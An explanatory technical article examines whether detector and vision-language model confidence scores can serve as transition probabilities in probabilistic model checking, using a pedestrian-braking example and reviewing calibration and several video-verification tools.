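# Whether detector confidence scores can serve as probabilities in probabilistic model checking

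## What does a probabilistic model checker compute, and what does a detector's confidence score say?

Probabilistic model checking computes how likely a system is to meet a requirement. An engineer describes the system as a mathematical model in which some steps happen with stated probabilities, and writes the requirement as a logical formula. A program called a model checker then computes the probability that the model satisfies the formula. *Probabilistic Model Checking* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2025) traces the field back to the 1980s, when its main purpose was to establish that randomised algorithms work correctly. Engineers have since applied the technique to airbag systems, pacemakers, railway infrastructure and mobile robots.

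Many newer applications of probabilistic model checking involve systems that use a camera and a neural network. For example, a self-driving car brakes when a detector reports a pedestrian. Detectors make mistakes, so a model of the car needs a probability for those mistakes. Several verification tools use the detector's confidence score, a number between 0 and 1 attached to each output, as a probability in the model, sometimes after adjusting it. Whether this is valid depends on what a probability in the model means and how the detector computes its score.

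### Markov chains, labels and runs

The simplest model that these programs accept is a Markov chain. It has a finite set of states, including a starting state, and for every state a list of possible next states with their probabilities. These probabilities depend only on the current state, not on how the system reached it. Each state also carries labels from a fixed list of atomic propositions, which are basic statements such as "a pedestrian is on the crossing". A proposition is true in exactly the states that carry its label.

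In the running example, a car approaches a crossing where a pedestrian is standing, and its detector checks for pedestrians three times on the way. Each check misses the pedestrian with probability 0.05, and the car fails to brake only if all three checks miss. Modeling this as a Markov chain requires five states.

| State | Meaning | Labels | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| s0 | before the first look | pedestrian | braking state 0.95, s1 0.05 |
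| s1 | one miss so far | pedestrian | braking state 0.95, s2 0.05 |
| s2 | two misses so far | pedestrian | braking state 0.95, failure state 0.05 |
| braking state | the car brakes | pedestrian, braking | itself, 1 |
| failure state | all three looks missed | pedestrian, failed | itself, 1 |

A run of the chain is a complete sequence of states from the start onwards. Probability is defined on sets of runs. The set of all runs that share a given beginning has a probability equal to the product of the transition probabilities along that beginning, a rule that *Probabilistic Obstruction Temporal Logic* (2024) sets out formally. Here, only the beginning that passes through s0, s1 and s2 ends in failure, and its probability is 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.000125, or one approach in 8,000.

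That multiplication assumes the looks are independent. From s1, the probability of another miss is 0.05 whatever caused the first one. But real looks at one pedestrian, a fraction of a second apart, share conditions such as fog or a dark coat.

### What the logic asks

Two widely used model checkers are PRISM and Storm. Both accept requirements in probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL), which adds probabilities to a language for talking about time. PRISM's *The P operator*, a page of the tool's manual, defines the main temporal operators for a single run:

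- "eventually a", written F a, is true of a run if a is true in at least one of its states;
- "always a", written G a, is true of a run if a is true in all of its states;
- "a until b", written a U b, is true of a run if b is true in some state and a is true in every state before it.

Any of these formulas can include a limit on the number of steps. Each is true or false of a given run, just as a label is true or false of a given state. An outer operator, P, gives the probability that a run makes the formula true. An engineer can test that probability against a threshold, as in P≥0.98 [ ... ], or ask for its value, as in P=? [ ... ].

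In the braking example, P=? [ F failed ] gives 0.000125 and P=? [ G not failed ] gives 0.999875. P=? [ F≤2 braking ], the probability that the car brakes within two looks, is 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.9975. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) applies a query of the same form as the first to a model of an aircraft that steers along a taxiway by camera, to find the probability that the aircraft eventually leaves the taxiway.

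Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2021), in *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy*, define the satisfaction probability as the expected value, over all runs, of a quantity that is 1 if a run satisfies the formula and 0 if it does not. So 0.000125 is the share of approaches that end without braking, if approaches go the way the model describes. It does not measure uncertainty about any one label. The logic cannot label a state "pedestrian, 80 per cent", so an engineer who wants to represent an unreliable detector has to put the unreliability on the transitions, some of which lead to states where a label holds and others to states where it does not. Each number on those transitions then represents how often something happens.

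The computation works backwards from the end. From s2 the probability of failure is 0.05. From s1 it is 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, and from s0 it is 0.05 × 0.0025 = 0.000125. Larger models contain loops, so the values of the states depend on one another, and the program solves a system of equations, usually by repeated approximation to a precision the user sets. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) analyses a children's board game in which the players win with probability 0.6314 under the best strategy. Loosening Storm's precision setting from its default of one in a million to 0.1 lowers the answer to 0.5815. This numerical error is easy to reduce, but the model checker cannot correct errors in the transition probabilities, because it takes them as given.

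### Choices and intervals

Many systems also involve decisions that nobody can sensibly assign a probability to, and a Markov decision process (MDP) can model them. Each state of an MDP has one or more available actions, and each action has its own distribution over next states. A Markov chain is an MDP with one action per state. A strategy is a rule for picking actions. Under a fixed strategy, the MDP behaves like a Markov chain, so the model checker can compute the highest and lowest satisfaction probability over all strategies. Suppose the car can run its detector in a fast mode that misses with probability 0.10. The probability of failure then ranges from 0.000125, if the car never uses the fast mode, to 0.001, if it uses that mode for all three looks.

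An interval MDP gives each transition a lower and an upper limit on its probability, and represents every ordinary MDP whose probabilities fit within those limits. PRISM and Storm can both analyse such models. *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues, 2025) uses one for a system much like the running example, an automatic emergency brake in a driving simulator that uses YOLO11 to detect objects. If an engineer knows only that each of the three looks in the running example misses with a probability between 0.03 and 0.08, the probability of failure lies between 0.000027 and 0.000512, a nineteenfold difference.

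Modest uncertainty about the inputs often changes the result considerably. In the board game, Volk and colleagues replaced the dice probability of 1/6 with an interval from 5/36 to 7/36. The players' best chance of winning then ranged from 0.43 to 0.80, and the shift in the dice mattered far more than the players' strategy. In the braking example, the miss probability is multiplied in three times, so doubling it from 0.05 to 0.10 makes failure eight times as likely. Users of such models therefore have good reason to ask where the input probabilities came from.

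### Where confidence scores come from

A neural network that sorts images into classes does not produce probabilities directly. Its last layer produces one number per class, called a logit, which can be any positive or negative number. The softmax function turns the logits z₁, ..., z_K of K classes into scores:

softmax(z)ₖ = exp(zₖ) / (exp(z₁) + ... + exp(z_K))

The softmax function guarantees only that the scores are positive and add up to 1, which gives them the form of a probability distribution. With logits of 2, 0 and −1 for "pedestrian", "cyclist" and "empty road", the scores are 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. Doubling every logit changes them to 0.98, 0.02 and 0.002. The network still picks the same class for every image, so it makes the same mistakes, even though its confidence in this image has risen.

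Most object detectors score each class separately with the sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), which turns a single logit z into a number between 0 and 1. So the scores for "pedestrian" and "cyclist" in the same box need not add up to 1, and both can be high.

A detector's score often also reflects how well the box fits the object. *You Only Look Once* (2015), which introduced the YOLO detector, defined confidence as the probability that a box contains an object multiplied by the overlap between the predicted box and the true one. Under this definition, if the network detects a pedestrian with certainty but its box overlaps the true one by only 0.6, the score should be 0.6. This does not mean that the pedestrian is absent in 40 per cent of such cases. The later YOLO11 trains its class scores with a yes-or-no loss, but box fit still influences them. According to *Cross-Modal Purification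 and Fusion for Small-Object RGB-D Transmission-Line Defect Detection* (2026), which uses the standard YOLO11 head, training chooses which candidate boxes count as positive examples partly by how well they fit.

Some recent detectors accept any short phrase instead of a fixed list of classes. *SAM 3* (Carion, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025) describes one from Meta that computes two scores, one for whether the named thing is present anywhere in the image and one for whether a particular candidate matches it, given that it is present. The final score is their product. This follows the form of the multiplication rule for probabilities, but the product of two sigmoids is a probability only if both sigmoids are probabilities. *TAG* (2026) shows that the presence score comes from a separate sigmoid for each phrase, so the model does not constrain how the scores for "pedestrian" and "person crossing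 the road" relate. The wording can also determine whether the model detects anything. *Training-Free Generalized Few-Shot Segmentation through Open-Vocabulary Semantic Arbitration* (2026) reports that SAM 3 found objects from their bare class names but returned nothing on any image tested when the prompt was "a photo of a ...".

CLIP-style models, which learn to match images with captions, compute the similarity between an image and a text. They turn each into a list of numbers, multiply the two lists term by term and add up the products. The sum is large when the image and text match. To get a score between 0 and 1, the user normally supplies several captions and applies a softmax to their similarities. *Multimodal Pretrained Models for Verifiable Sequential Decision-Making* (2023) uses normalised scores of this sort to decide which atomic propositions are true in a robot's surroundings.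 With a softmax, the score of "a pedestrian on the crossing" depends on the other captions in the list. Each added caption puts another term in the denominator and lowers the score, even though the scene has not changed.

A vision-language model, which answers questions about images in words, can also provide a confidence score. The user asks whether a pedestrian is on the crossing and reads off the probability that the model assigns to "Yes" as its next token, or unit of text. *Neuro-Symbolic Evaluation of Text-to-Video Models using Formal Verification* (Sharan, Choi and colleagues, 2024) does this with the answers "True" and "False". It applies a softmax to the logits of the answer's tokens and, if the answer has several tokens, multiplies their probabilities. Such a score is the probability that the model would give that answer if it sampled its words according to its own scores. It indicates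 whether a pedestrian is on the crossing only to the extent that the model's answers are accurate.

Scores from different detectors are not on a common scale either. *From Pixels to Concepts* (2026) tested several phrase-driven detectors on the same benchmark and found that the best score cut-off was 0.2 for OWLv2 and Grounded SAM2 and 0.15 for OpenSeeD and YOLO-World. If these scores were probabilities, each of these detectors would perform best when its reports included objects that were probably not there.

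### What training rewards, and what calibration requires

The way networks are trained gives a reason to treat their scores as probabilities. Training usually minimises the log loss, also called cross-entropy, which is the sum of −log(score of the correct label) over the training images. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) points out that this loss is lowest in expectation exactly when the network's output equals the true distribution of labels given the image. With unlimited data and perfect optimisation, the score for "pedestrian" would be the true probability, given the image, that it shows a pedestrian.

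Real training falls well short of that ideal. The data are finite, and each image normally comes with a single label that is either right or wrong. Once a large network classifies nearly all of its training images correctly, it can still lower the loss by raising its scores. *The Devil is in the Margin* (2021) describes this geometrically as a push towards the corner where one class has a score of 1 and the others have 0. Guo and colleagues observed the effect in a 110-layer network trained on CIFAR-100, a standard collection of small photographs in 100 classes. Late in training, the network's scores became worse as probabilities, as measured by log loss on unseen images, even though its error rate on those images fell from 29 to 27 per cent.

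A developer who cares about accuracy will keep that network. Average precision, the standard measure for detectors, encourages this choice because, as Carion and colleagues note, it does not account for calibration. Their own evaluation counts only predictions that score above 0.5, which penalises scores on the wrong side of that threshold but does not require predictions scored 0.9 to be correct nine times in ten.

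Calibration is the name for the property that is missing. Write Ŷ for the class that the network predicts, P̂ for its confidence and Y for the true class. Guo and colleagues call a network perfectly calibrated if

P( Ŷ = Y | P̂ = p ) = p for every p between 0 and 1.

If a network is calibrated, about 80 of every 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8 should be correct. This definition covers only the class the network ranks highest. Checking an atomic proposition such as "a pedestrian is on the crossing" requires the score for "pedestrian" even when another class scores higher. *Neural Clamping* (2022) treats this stricter requirement separately, as class-wise calibration. Among all images that the network gives a pedestrian score of p, a fraction p must show a pedestrian.

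Both versions describe a whole population of images. A single image cannot show whether a score of 0.8 was right, and no finite sample can show whether the scores are calibrated at every value of p. Researchers therefore group predictions into bins of similar confidence and compare each bin's average confidence with its share of correct answers. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between the two, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin. A perfectly calibrated network has an ECE of zero, but modern networks often have one well above zero before correction. Schäfers, Krale and colleagues (2026), in *Perception-Based Beliefs for POMDPs with Visual Observations*, warn that a classifier's outputs reflect its training experience "rather than true posterior likelihoods", where a posterior is the probability of a state of the world given the image.

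Verification tools use such outputs anyway. *Specification-Driven Video Search via Foundation Models and Formal Verification* (2023) collects a softmax score for every proposition in every frame of a video, adjusts the scores using separate data, and builds a probabilistic model from them. Suppose an engineer models the crossing this way but skips the adjustment. The detector reports "pedestrian" with a score of 0.95 on each look, so the engineer assigns 0.95 to the transition to braking and 0.05 to the transition to a miss. PRISM returns 0.000125, as before, and the arithmetic is correct. But in the original example 0.05 was how often a look missed a pedestrian, and now it is 1 minus the output of a sigmoid. How far can the result be trusted when a detector's score replaces the event frequency the model needs?

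## How do existing tools turn confidence scores into probabilities in a model?

Between 2023 and 2026, researchers at the University of Texas at Austin developed six video tools that turn confidence scores into transition probabilities. They developed the latest one with Case Western Reserve University. Each tool converts a video into a Markov chain called a video automaton. The model checker Storm then computes the probability that the video satisfies a temporal-logic formula.

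*Specification-Driven Video Search via Foundation Models and Formal Verification*, by Yunhao Yang and three co-authors, describes the original tool, which searches a collection for videos that match a description, such as "never show faces". The other five tools reuse its chain but change where the scores come from, how the tool adjusts them, and what it does with the result.

### Building a video automaton

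The user describes an event or a rule in ordinary words. GPT-4 turns the noun phrases into atomic propositions and writes the formula. For "never show faces", the only proposition is "faces" and the formula is G not faces. The tool then takes frames from the video at regular intervals, often one per second. It gets a confidence score for each proposition in each frame from Grounded-SAM, a detector that accepts any short phrase.

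Yang and colleagues do not put this score into the model directly. They first estimate how often detections with a given score are right. Take all detections whose scores fall in some narrow range, and let N be their number and C the number that are correct. The "classification accuracy" for that range is C/N. To measure it, the researchers ran Grounded-SAM on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They gave the detector the complete list of labels with each image and counted a detection as correct if it matched the image's own label. Then they fitted a logistic curve to the results:

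M(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−50 · (x − 0.56)))

Here x is the confidence score and M(x) is the estimated accuracy. The midpoint, 0.56, is the score at which the estimate reaches one half, and the slope of 50 makes the curve almost a step. A score of 0.50 maps to about 0.05, and a score of 0.60 maps to about 0.88. For detections on ImageNet with a score of 0.50, the fitted curve gives an estimate of about one in 20 correct, whereas reading the raw score as a probability would imply that half are correct.

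On ImageNet, detections that scored above 0.64 were always correct and those below 0.38 were always wrong. The tool therefore sets M(x) to exactly 1 at scores of 0.64 and above, and to exactly 0 at 0.38 and below. The curve gives 0.98 and 0.0001 at those points, so the change looks small. The researchers added these cut-offs to keep the chain manageable, because states that no transition can reach drop out.

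The chain begins with an unlabelled starting state. Each frame then adds one state for every combination of true and false propositions, which makes 2^|P| states for |P| propositions. A five-minute video with one frame per second and five propositions could need 300 × 32 = 9,600 states. The probability of entering a state is the product of M(x) for each proposition that is true in that state and 1 − M(x) for each one that is false.

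Suppose a detector scores "pedestrian" at 0.60 and "stop sign" at 0.50 in one frame of the pedestrian crossing. These scores map to 0.88 and 0.05, and the frame adds four states to the model.

| State | Calculation | Probability of entering it |
|---|---|---|
| pedestrian and stop sign | 0.88 × 0.05 | 0.04 |
| pedestrian only | 0.88 × 0.95 | 0.84 |
| stop sign only | 0.12 × 0.05 | 0.01 |
| neither | 0.12 × 0.95 | 0.11 |

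In the next frame, "pedestrian" scores 0.58, which maps to 0.73, and "stop sign" scores 0.70, which the upper cut-off turns into 1. Two of the four possible states therefore have probability zero and disappear. The remaining two are "pedestrian and stop sign", with probability 0.73, and "stop sign only", with probability 0.27. Every state in the first frame transitions to these two states with these probabilities.

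A run in which no pedestrian appears must pass through a pedestrian-free state in both frames, so Storm computes the probability of G not pedestrian as 0.12 × 0.27 = 0.03. Raw scores would have given 0.40 × 0.42 = 0.17. The video search tool normally returns a video if its satisfaction probability is above 0.5, so a search for clips without pedestrians would exclude this one in both cases. Yang and colleagues ran the "never show faces" search on three college promotional videos and got satisfaction probabilities of 0.007, 1 and 0.

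### How the later tools changed the recipe

*Towards Neuro-Symbolic Video Understanding* (Choi, Goel and colleagues, 2024) adapts the construction to find scenes inside long videos. Its system, NSVS-TL, works with several detectors, including YOLOv8, Mask R-CNN and CLIP. It keeps the logistic map but fits a separate slope and midpoint for each detector and chooses the cut-offs by experiment. This change is sensible because confidence scales vary so much between detectors.

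NSVS-TL also filters frames, adding one to the chain only if its adjusted scores and the logical structure of the query make it relevant. When the chain satisfies the formula, the system returns the chain's frames as a scene, empties the chain and starts again. The satisfaction probability therefore applies to a selected sequence of frames, not the whole video.

An illustration in that paper shows how much selection can change the numbers. In a video of a school zone, the transitions into one frame have probability 0.62 for "children only", 0.24 for "sign only" and 0.14 for both. These add up to 1, so "neither" has probability zero. Multiplying two separate scores cannot produce these numbers, because "neither" would have probability zero only if one of the scores were 1, and then one of the "only" states would also have probability zero. The numbers would fit if the system started from scores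 of about 0.18 for the sign and 0.37 for children, dropped the empty state and rescaled the others. In that case, the system in effect assumes that the frame shows at least one of the two, which raises the probability of children from 0.37 to 0.76.

NeuS-V, a tool by Sharan and colleagues, grades text-to-video models by checking whether a generated clip shows the events in its prompt in the right order. Its confidence scores are the answer probabilities of a vision-language model that processes three frames at a time. In one of the paper's examples, which has five propositions about a cyclist, "cyclist turns" has a probability of 0.8 and "cyclist avoids obstacle" has a probability of 0.9. The transition to the state in which both are true has a probability of 0.72, the product of the two, so the other three propositions must be certain.

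To adjust these scores, Sharan and colleagues used 40,000 image-caption pairs based on COCO Captions, a collection of photographs with human descriptions. They created wrong pairs by attaching a random caption from another image. Then they tried every threshold and kept the one that classified the most pairs correctly as "match" or "no match". The function that adjusts the scores uses this threshold. But a good threshold does not make the scores calibrated, because pairs scoring 0.8 could be true matches 60 per cent or 99 per cent of the time without changing the best threshold.

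NeuS-V also converts each satisfaction probability from the model checker into a percentile rank among those of a large sample of generated videos. It does this for four kinds of formula, covering for example which objects appear and how they are arranged, and averages the results. A score of 0.9 on any one of the four means that the clip did at least as well as about 90 per cent of the sample, not that it matches its prompt with a probability of 0.9.

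*We'll Fix it in Post* (Choi, Sharan et al., 2025) uses the chain to repair generated videos. Its tool, NeuS-E, takes one proposition at a time, sets that proposition's score to 1 throughout the video, and recomputes the satisfaction probability. The weakest proposition is the one that raises this probability most. A similar test finds the frame where that proposition most affects the probability, and the text-to-video model regenerates the clip from that frame.

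Suppose a formula requires three propositions to hold together in one frame, with scores of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.8. The satisfaction probability is 0.144. Setting each score to 1 in turn raises it to 0.16, 0.72 and 0.18, so the tool picks the second proposition. It would make the same choice after any adjustment that kept the scores in the same order, so the scores don't need to be probabilities for this use. This matters because the paper repeats NeuS-V's adjustment for the InternVL2 and LLaMA-3.2 models, but runs its experiments on the newer InternVL2.5-8B.

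NeuS-QA answers questions about long videos. In Shah, Sharan and colleagues (2025), in *NeuS-QA*, the chain serves to find the part of the video that a question refers to, and a vision-language model then sees only that part. The tool adjusts its Yes/No scores on a held-out validation set. It extends the chain step by step and passes each new satisfaction probability c through a further function:

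F(c) = 1 / (1 + exp(−γ(c − τ)))

Here τ is a confidence threshold and γ sets the function's steepness. Shah and colleagues call the output calibrated, meaning that the function suppresses values below the threshold and preserves high ones. The function has the same shape as the map for Grounded-SAM, but that map's slope and midpoint came from counting correct detections, while τ and γ are search settings.

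NeuS-QA asks a vision-language model about every proposition in every part of a video, which takes almost 16 minutes for an hour-long video. *RT-NeuS* (Liang, Shah and colleagues, 2026) cuts this to about one minute, mainly by asking fewer questions. It first uses CLIP to compare each frame with each proposition. Frames that resemble none of the propositions, and are not close to a frame that does, get a probability of 0 for every proposition without being passed to the vision-language model. In hour-long videos, this applies to about three-quarters of the frames. Many of the rest get the values of an earlier frame that looks nearly the same. RT-NeuS keeps most of NeuS-QA's other settings, including its adjustment of scores, and adds many zeros and copied values that have not been tested on a calibration set.

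### What the construction assumes

Yang and colleagues' main stated assumption is that the detector performs consistently on data outside its training set. If so, the accuracy measured on ImageNet is also the probability that a detection in a real video is correct. On this basis, they claim "probabilistic guarantees" for their search. Liang and colleagues likewise claim to preserve formal guarantees. The guarantees cover the step from the chain to the satisfaction probability. Shah and colleagues accurately note that the verifier is exact by construction, but that the quality of the output depends heavily on the model that detects the events.

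A curve fitted on ImageNet may not carry over to video from a car. ImageNet photographs usually show one main object, while a street scene contains many small and partly hidden ones. On ImageNet the detector chose from the complete list of labels, but in a video search it chooses from only a handful of phrases, so it has fewer ways to be wrong. The ImageNet test also counted a detection as correct only if it matched the photograph's single label. If a photograph labelled "dog" also showed a ball, a correct detection of the ball would count as an error. The curve could therefore be too pessimistic for street scenes as easily as too optimistic.

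The curve is so steep that a small shift in its midpoint can change the probabilities substantially. If the midpoint for driving video were 0.60 instead of 0.56, a score of 0.60 would map to a probability of 0.50 instead of 0.88. Much larger shifts are plausible. In *From Pixels to Concepts*, the best cut-off for Grounded SAM2, a successor to the detector used here, was only 0.2, but the map for Grounded-SAM gives every detection with a score that low a probability of 0.

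The tests of NSVS-TL also suggest that performance varies with the data. Choi and colleagues used artificial videos, made by stitching together photographs from COCO and ImageNet, and real driving videos from Waymo and nuScenes. They measured F1, which combines the share of returned frames that are correct with the share of correct frames that are returned. For queries of the form "A until B", the system with YOLOv8x scored 0.72 on the stitched videos, 0.48 on Waymo and 0.32 on nuScenes. With Mask R-CNN, it scored 0.75, 0.83 and 0.64. F1 does not measure calibration, and the driving scenes differ from the stitched ones in more than appearance. Still, an engineer whose detector's results fall by half on new data has little reason to expect its score-to-accuracy curve to stay the same.

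The COCO pairs behind NeuS-V have a different problem. A random caption usually describes a completely different scene, so it is easy to reject. Judging a generated video can require finer distinctions, such as whether a cyclist is signalling a turn or merely riding along. A vision-language model that is almost always right about random captions can be wrong much more often about these near misses. The mix of true and false captions also matters, because the researchers chose it and it need not resemble the mix of true and false propositions in a generated video.

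Another weakness is that the map does not account for objects the detector misses. The accuracy C/N is computed only from detections, so it measures how often a pedestrian is present when the detector reports one with a given score. It does not measure how often the detector misses a pedestrian who is there, which is the frequency the engineer needs in the braking example. When Grounded-SAM reports nothing, there is no score to look up on the curve, and the tool treats the proposition as false. The chain then gives "pedestrian" a probability of 0 in that frame, as if the crossing were certain to be empty.

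Shah and colleagues report that a single missed detection can make the model checker treat a formula as unsatisfied, most often when the event is brief, subtle or partly hidden. Liang and colleagues note that if their CLIP filter wrongly discards a frame, no later step can recover it, so they set the filter to keep doubtful frames. The upper cut-off can cause the opposite error by treating a false detection as certain. If Grounded-SAM mistakes one poster for a face with a score of 0.65, the probability of "never show faces" becomes exactly 0, whatever the other frames contain.

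The chain's next state also does not depend on its current one. All states of one frame have the same outgoing probabilities, because these come only from the scores of the next frame. If "pedestrian" scores 0.70, 0.50 and 0.70 in three consecutive frames, the mapped values are 1, 0.05 and 1, and the probability that a pedestrian is there throughout is 0.05. A person watching the clip would assume that the pedestrian was there the whole time, but the chain cannot represent this dependence between frames.

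The frames of a recording are fixed, and in each one a pedestrian either is or is not on the crossing. The different runs of a video automaton are therefore different guesses about what one recording shows, not different things the car might do. In a driving video analysed by Yang and colleagues, the rule "slow down after seeing the stop sign or red light" had a satisfaction probability of 73 per cent. Because people had labelled by hand when the driver braked, all the uncertainty in that number comes from the detector's reading of signs and lights. It does not mean that the driver obeys the rule on 73 of 100 journeys, which is how an engineer would normally read the output of a probabilistic model checker.

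NeuS-V shows that such a score can depend strongly on which vision-language model examines the video and how many frames it sees at once. Sharan and colleagues scored videos from the generator Gen-3, and the average was 0.92 with LLaMA-3.2 and 0.86 with InternVL2-8B when each model looked at single frames. The average fell to 0.61 when InternVL2-8B saw three frames at a time.

### What the experiments tested

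An experiment can check whether satisfaction probabilities are right as beliefs about recordings by collecting many videos with a satisfaction probability near 0.7 and counting how many satisfy the formula. Yang and colleagues did this for two collections: HMDB-51, a set of short clips with annotations of private details such as faces and gender, and nuScenes, whose images they grouped into ten-frame driving clips. They sorted the videos into 20 bins by satisfaction probability and used the annotations to determine which videos satisfied the formulas.

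The method worked well as a search tool. With the threshold at 0.5, precision was about 90 per cent on HMDB-51 and 95 per cent on nuScenes, and the tool found more than 80 per cent of the matching videos in both. The results for individual bins were more mixed. The researchers report the share of videos in each bin that fall on the correct side of 0.5. This share was above 95 per cent near 0 and 1, where most of the videos are, but near 0.5 it dropped below 40 per cent on HMDB-51 and below 50 per cent on nuScenes. If the probabilities were calibrated, the share would fall below 50 per cent only by chance. Few videos had probabilities in the middle, so chance may explain part of the shortfall.

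The good results at the ends of the probability range are also less precise than a safety analysis would need. A chain often yields a satisfaction probability of exactly 0 or 1, because the cut-offs have removed every alternative. Those values would be calibrated only if they were never wrong, and an accuracy "above 95 percent" allows up to about one error in every 20 videos. That is accurate enough for a search engine, but in the braking example it would not distinguish a failure probability of 0.04 from one of 0.000125.

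The evaluations of the later tools measured how well each one did its job.

| Tool | What the researchers measured | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| NSVS-TL, by Choi and colleagues | F1 score for finding scenes in driving videos | 9 to 15 per cent better than having GPT-4 reason about the order of events |
| NeuS-V, by Sharan and colleagues | correlation with human ratings of how well a video matches its prompt | 0.48 to 0.62 for four video generators |
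| NeuS-E, by Choi and colleagues | NeuS-V score, blind human preference, and a separate benchmark | people preferred the edited video in 52 per cent of trials; the benchmark score for one generator rose from 0.394 to 0.505 |
| NeuS-QA, by Shah and colleagues | share of correct answers about long videos | GPT-4o improved from 50 to 58 per cent |
| RT-NeuS, by Liang and colleagues | share of correct answers, and time | accuracy rose from 62 to 67 per cent; average time fell from 550 to 42 seconds |

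These are real improvements, but none of the measures requires the scores to be probabilities. F1 and answer accuracy depend on which frames the tool selects, so changing the scores affects them only if it changes the selection. Halving every score would not change a correlation. NeuS-E's human judges saw only the finished videos.

NeuS-V's comparison of vision-language models offers some evidence about the scores themselves. LLaMA-3.2 gave the highest averages for all four generators, but its correlation with human ratings was between −0.02 and 0.16. Sharan and colleagues conclude that the model remained overconfident even after they tried to calibrate it, because its probabilities were so heavily skewed. A tool that used LLaMA-3.2 would still produce a valid Markov chain, and Storm would return a satisfaction probability for every video.

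## Which probability does the model need?

In the crossing model, the probability of the transition to braking is the chance that the detector finds a pedestrian who is there in one look. A detector's score can at best be the chance that a pedestrian is there, given one image. These are different probabilities, and in some systems a softmax output is neither, because the system samples its next step from it.

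| Probability | Example at the crossing | Where it belongs |
|---|---|---|
| sampling probability: how often the system picks an output | a driving policy draws "brake" from its softmax | models of systems that choose at random, such as text generators |
| observation model: how often a detector gives an output in a true state | the detector reports a pedestrian who is there | verification of a design before deployment |
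| posterior: how likely a state is, given an image | a pedestrian is there, given the latest image | planning and monitoring during one run |

### When the softmax is the transition probability

A language model produces text one token at a time. It computes a softmax over all possible next tokens, and a sampler draws one from that distribution. If the softmax gives a token 0.7, the sampler picks it 70 per cent of the time. This follows from how the program works, so establishing it requires no labelled data. Calibration is irrelevant here because the number does not predict anything outside the program.

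In *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models*, Spieker, Gross and Gotlieb (2026) build a Markov chain on this basis. Each state is the sequence of tokens so far, and each transition carries the softmax value of the next token. The full chain would be enormous, so their tool follows only tokens with a probability of at least 0.5 per cent and sends the rest of the probability to a dead-end state. The same researchers' earlier tool, applied to models such as Llama and Gemma in *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025), handles unlikely tokens in a similar way. Rescaling the remaining probabilities to add up to 1 would have been simpler, but the transitions would no longer match the language model's probabilities.

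This pruning gives a guaranteed interval for the probability that the output is acceptable. The pruned chain gives the lower bound, because every path that the tool keeps is real and has its real probability. The upper bound adds all the discarded probability, as if every discarded path had led to an acceptable output.

Spieker and colleagues tested a small GPT-2 model that plans the manufacturing steps for a machine part. After training on 70 per cent of the data, the model got every test part right when it always took the most likely token. Under sampling, the average probability of a well-formed plan, calculated from the chain, was at least 0.974. With 15 per cent of the data, the model still got every test part right when it took the most likely token, but the lower limit under sampling fell to 0.907.

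The chain must match the way the deployed system picks tokens. Many samplers divide the logits by a number called the temperature before applying the softmax, and each temperature gives a different chain. For the better-trained planning models, at least 97 per cent of parts had a correctly ordered plan with probability 0.9 or more at temperatures up to 1.0, but that share dropped sharply at 1.3. If the system always takes the most likely token, the chain must give that token a transition probability of 1, even if its softmax value is 0.7.

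Exact sampling probabilities also don't guarantee correct output. In a second test, Spieker and colleagues checked a model that writes molecules as strings of characters, and used a chemistry program to determine whether each string was a valid molecule. For the prompts that led to at least one valid molecule, the average probability of a complete string was 0.248, but the average probability of a valid molecule was 0.084.

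NeuS-V, the tool that grades generated videos, shows how easy it is to confuse the two uses. Its video automaton takes the sampling probability of the answer "True" as the probability that the event appears in the clip, and calibration matters for that use.

### What a closed-loop model needs

Most detectors report a pedestrian whenever the score passes a threshold, rather than sampling, so the same image always produces the same report. The randomness comes from the images. A pedestrian on the crossing can appear in bright sun, behind a van or in a dark coat, and the detector misses some of these views.

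Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, show where this randomness enters a model. A sensor turns the true state s into an image, a network turns the image into an output y, a controller g turns the output into an action, and the dynamics f give the next state. The model replaces the sensor and the network with one table, α, in which α(s)(y) is the probability of output y when the true state is s. The transition probabilities are then

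P(s, s′) = Σ_y α(s)(y) · [f(s, g(y)) = s′]

where the square bracket is 1 if output y leads to state s′ and 0 otherwise. When a pedestrian is on the crossing, the car brakes with the combined probability of all outputs that make the controller brake. The table α is the observation model, and its entries come from counts of the network's outputs on images with known true states. No confidence score appears in the formula.

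An observation model holds only under particular conditions. TaxiNet, a Boeing network that helps an aircraft follow a taxiway, estimated the aircraft's heading correctly in 91.25 per cent of bright images and 53.87 per cent of dark ones. Watson and colleagues therefore use a separate table for each lighting condition. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) makes the same dependence explicit. Each state of its chain pairs the true state with the network's estimate, and the distribution of environments determines the transition probabilities. Cleaveland and colleagues' emergency-brake model is also a closed-loop model of this type, but it uses intervals instead of exact values.

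Some controllers use the score itself, for instance to brake gently at 0.6 and hard at 0.9. The score is then part of the output y, and the model needs the probability of each range of scores when a pedestrian is present. If scores around 0.9 occur in 30 per cent of images with a pedestrian, the transition for that range has probability 0.30, and the 0.9 only identifies which output occurred.

### How Bayes' rule connects the two

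Bayes' rule links the observation model to the posterior. For a state s and an image x,

P(s | x) = P(x | s) · P(s) / P(x)

P(s) is the base rate, the share of all images that come from state s. The same rule applies to a detector's report. If the detector reports a fraction d of the pedestrians who are there, raises a false alarm in a fraction a of the images without one, and pedestrians are present in a fraction π of all images, then

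P(pedestrian | report) = d·π / (d·π + a·(1 − π))

The table shows how many reports a detector makes in 10,000 images at two base rates, if its detection rate is 95 per cent and its false-alarm rate is 5 per cent.

| Base rate | Pedestrians reported | False alarms | Share of reports that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| one half | 4,750 of 5,000 | 250 of 5,000 | 95% |
| 2 per cent | 190 of 200 | 490 of 9,800 | 28% |

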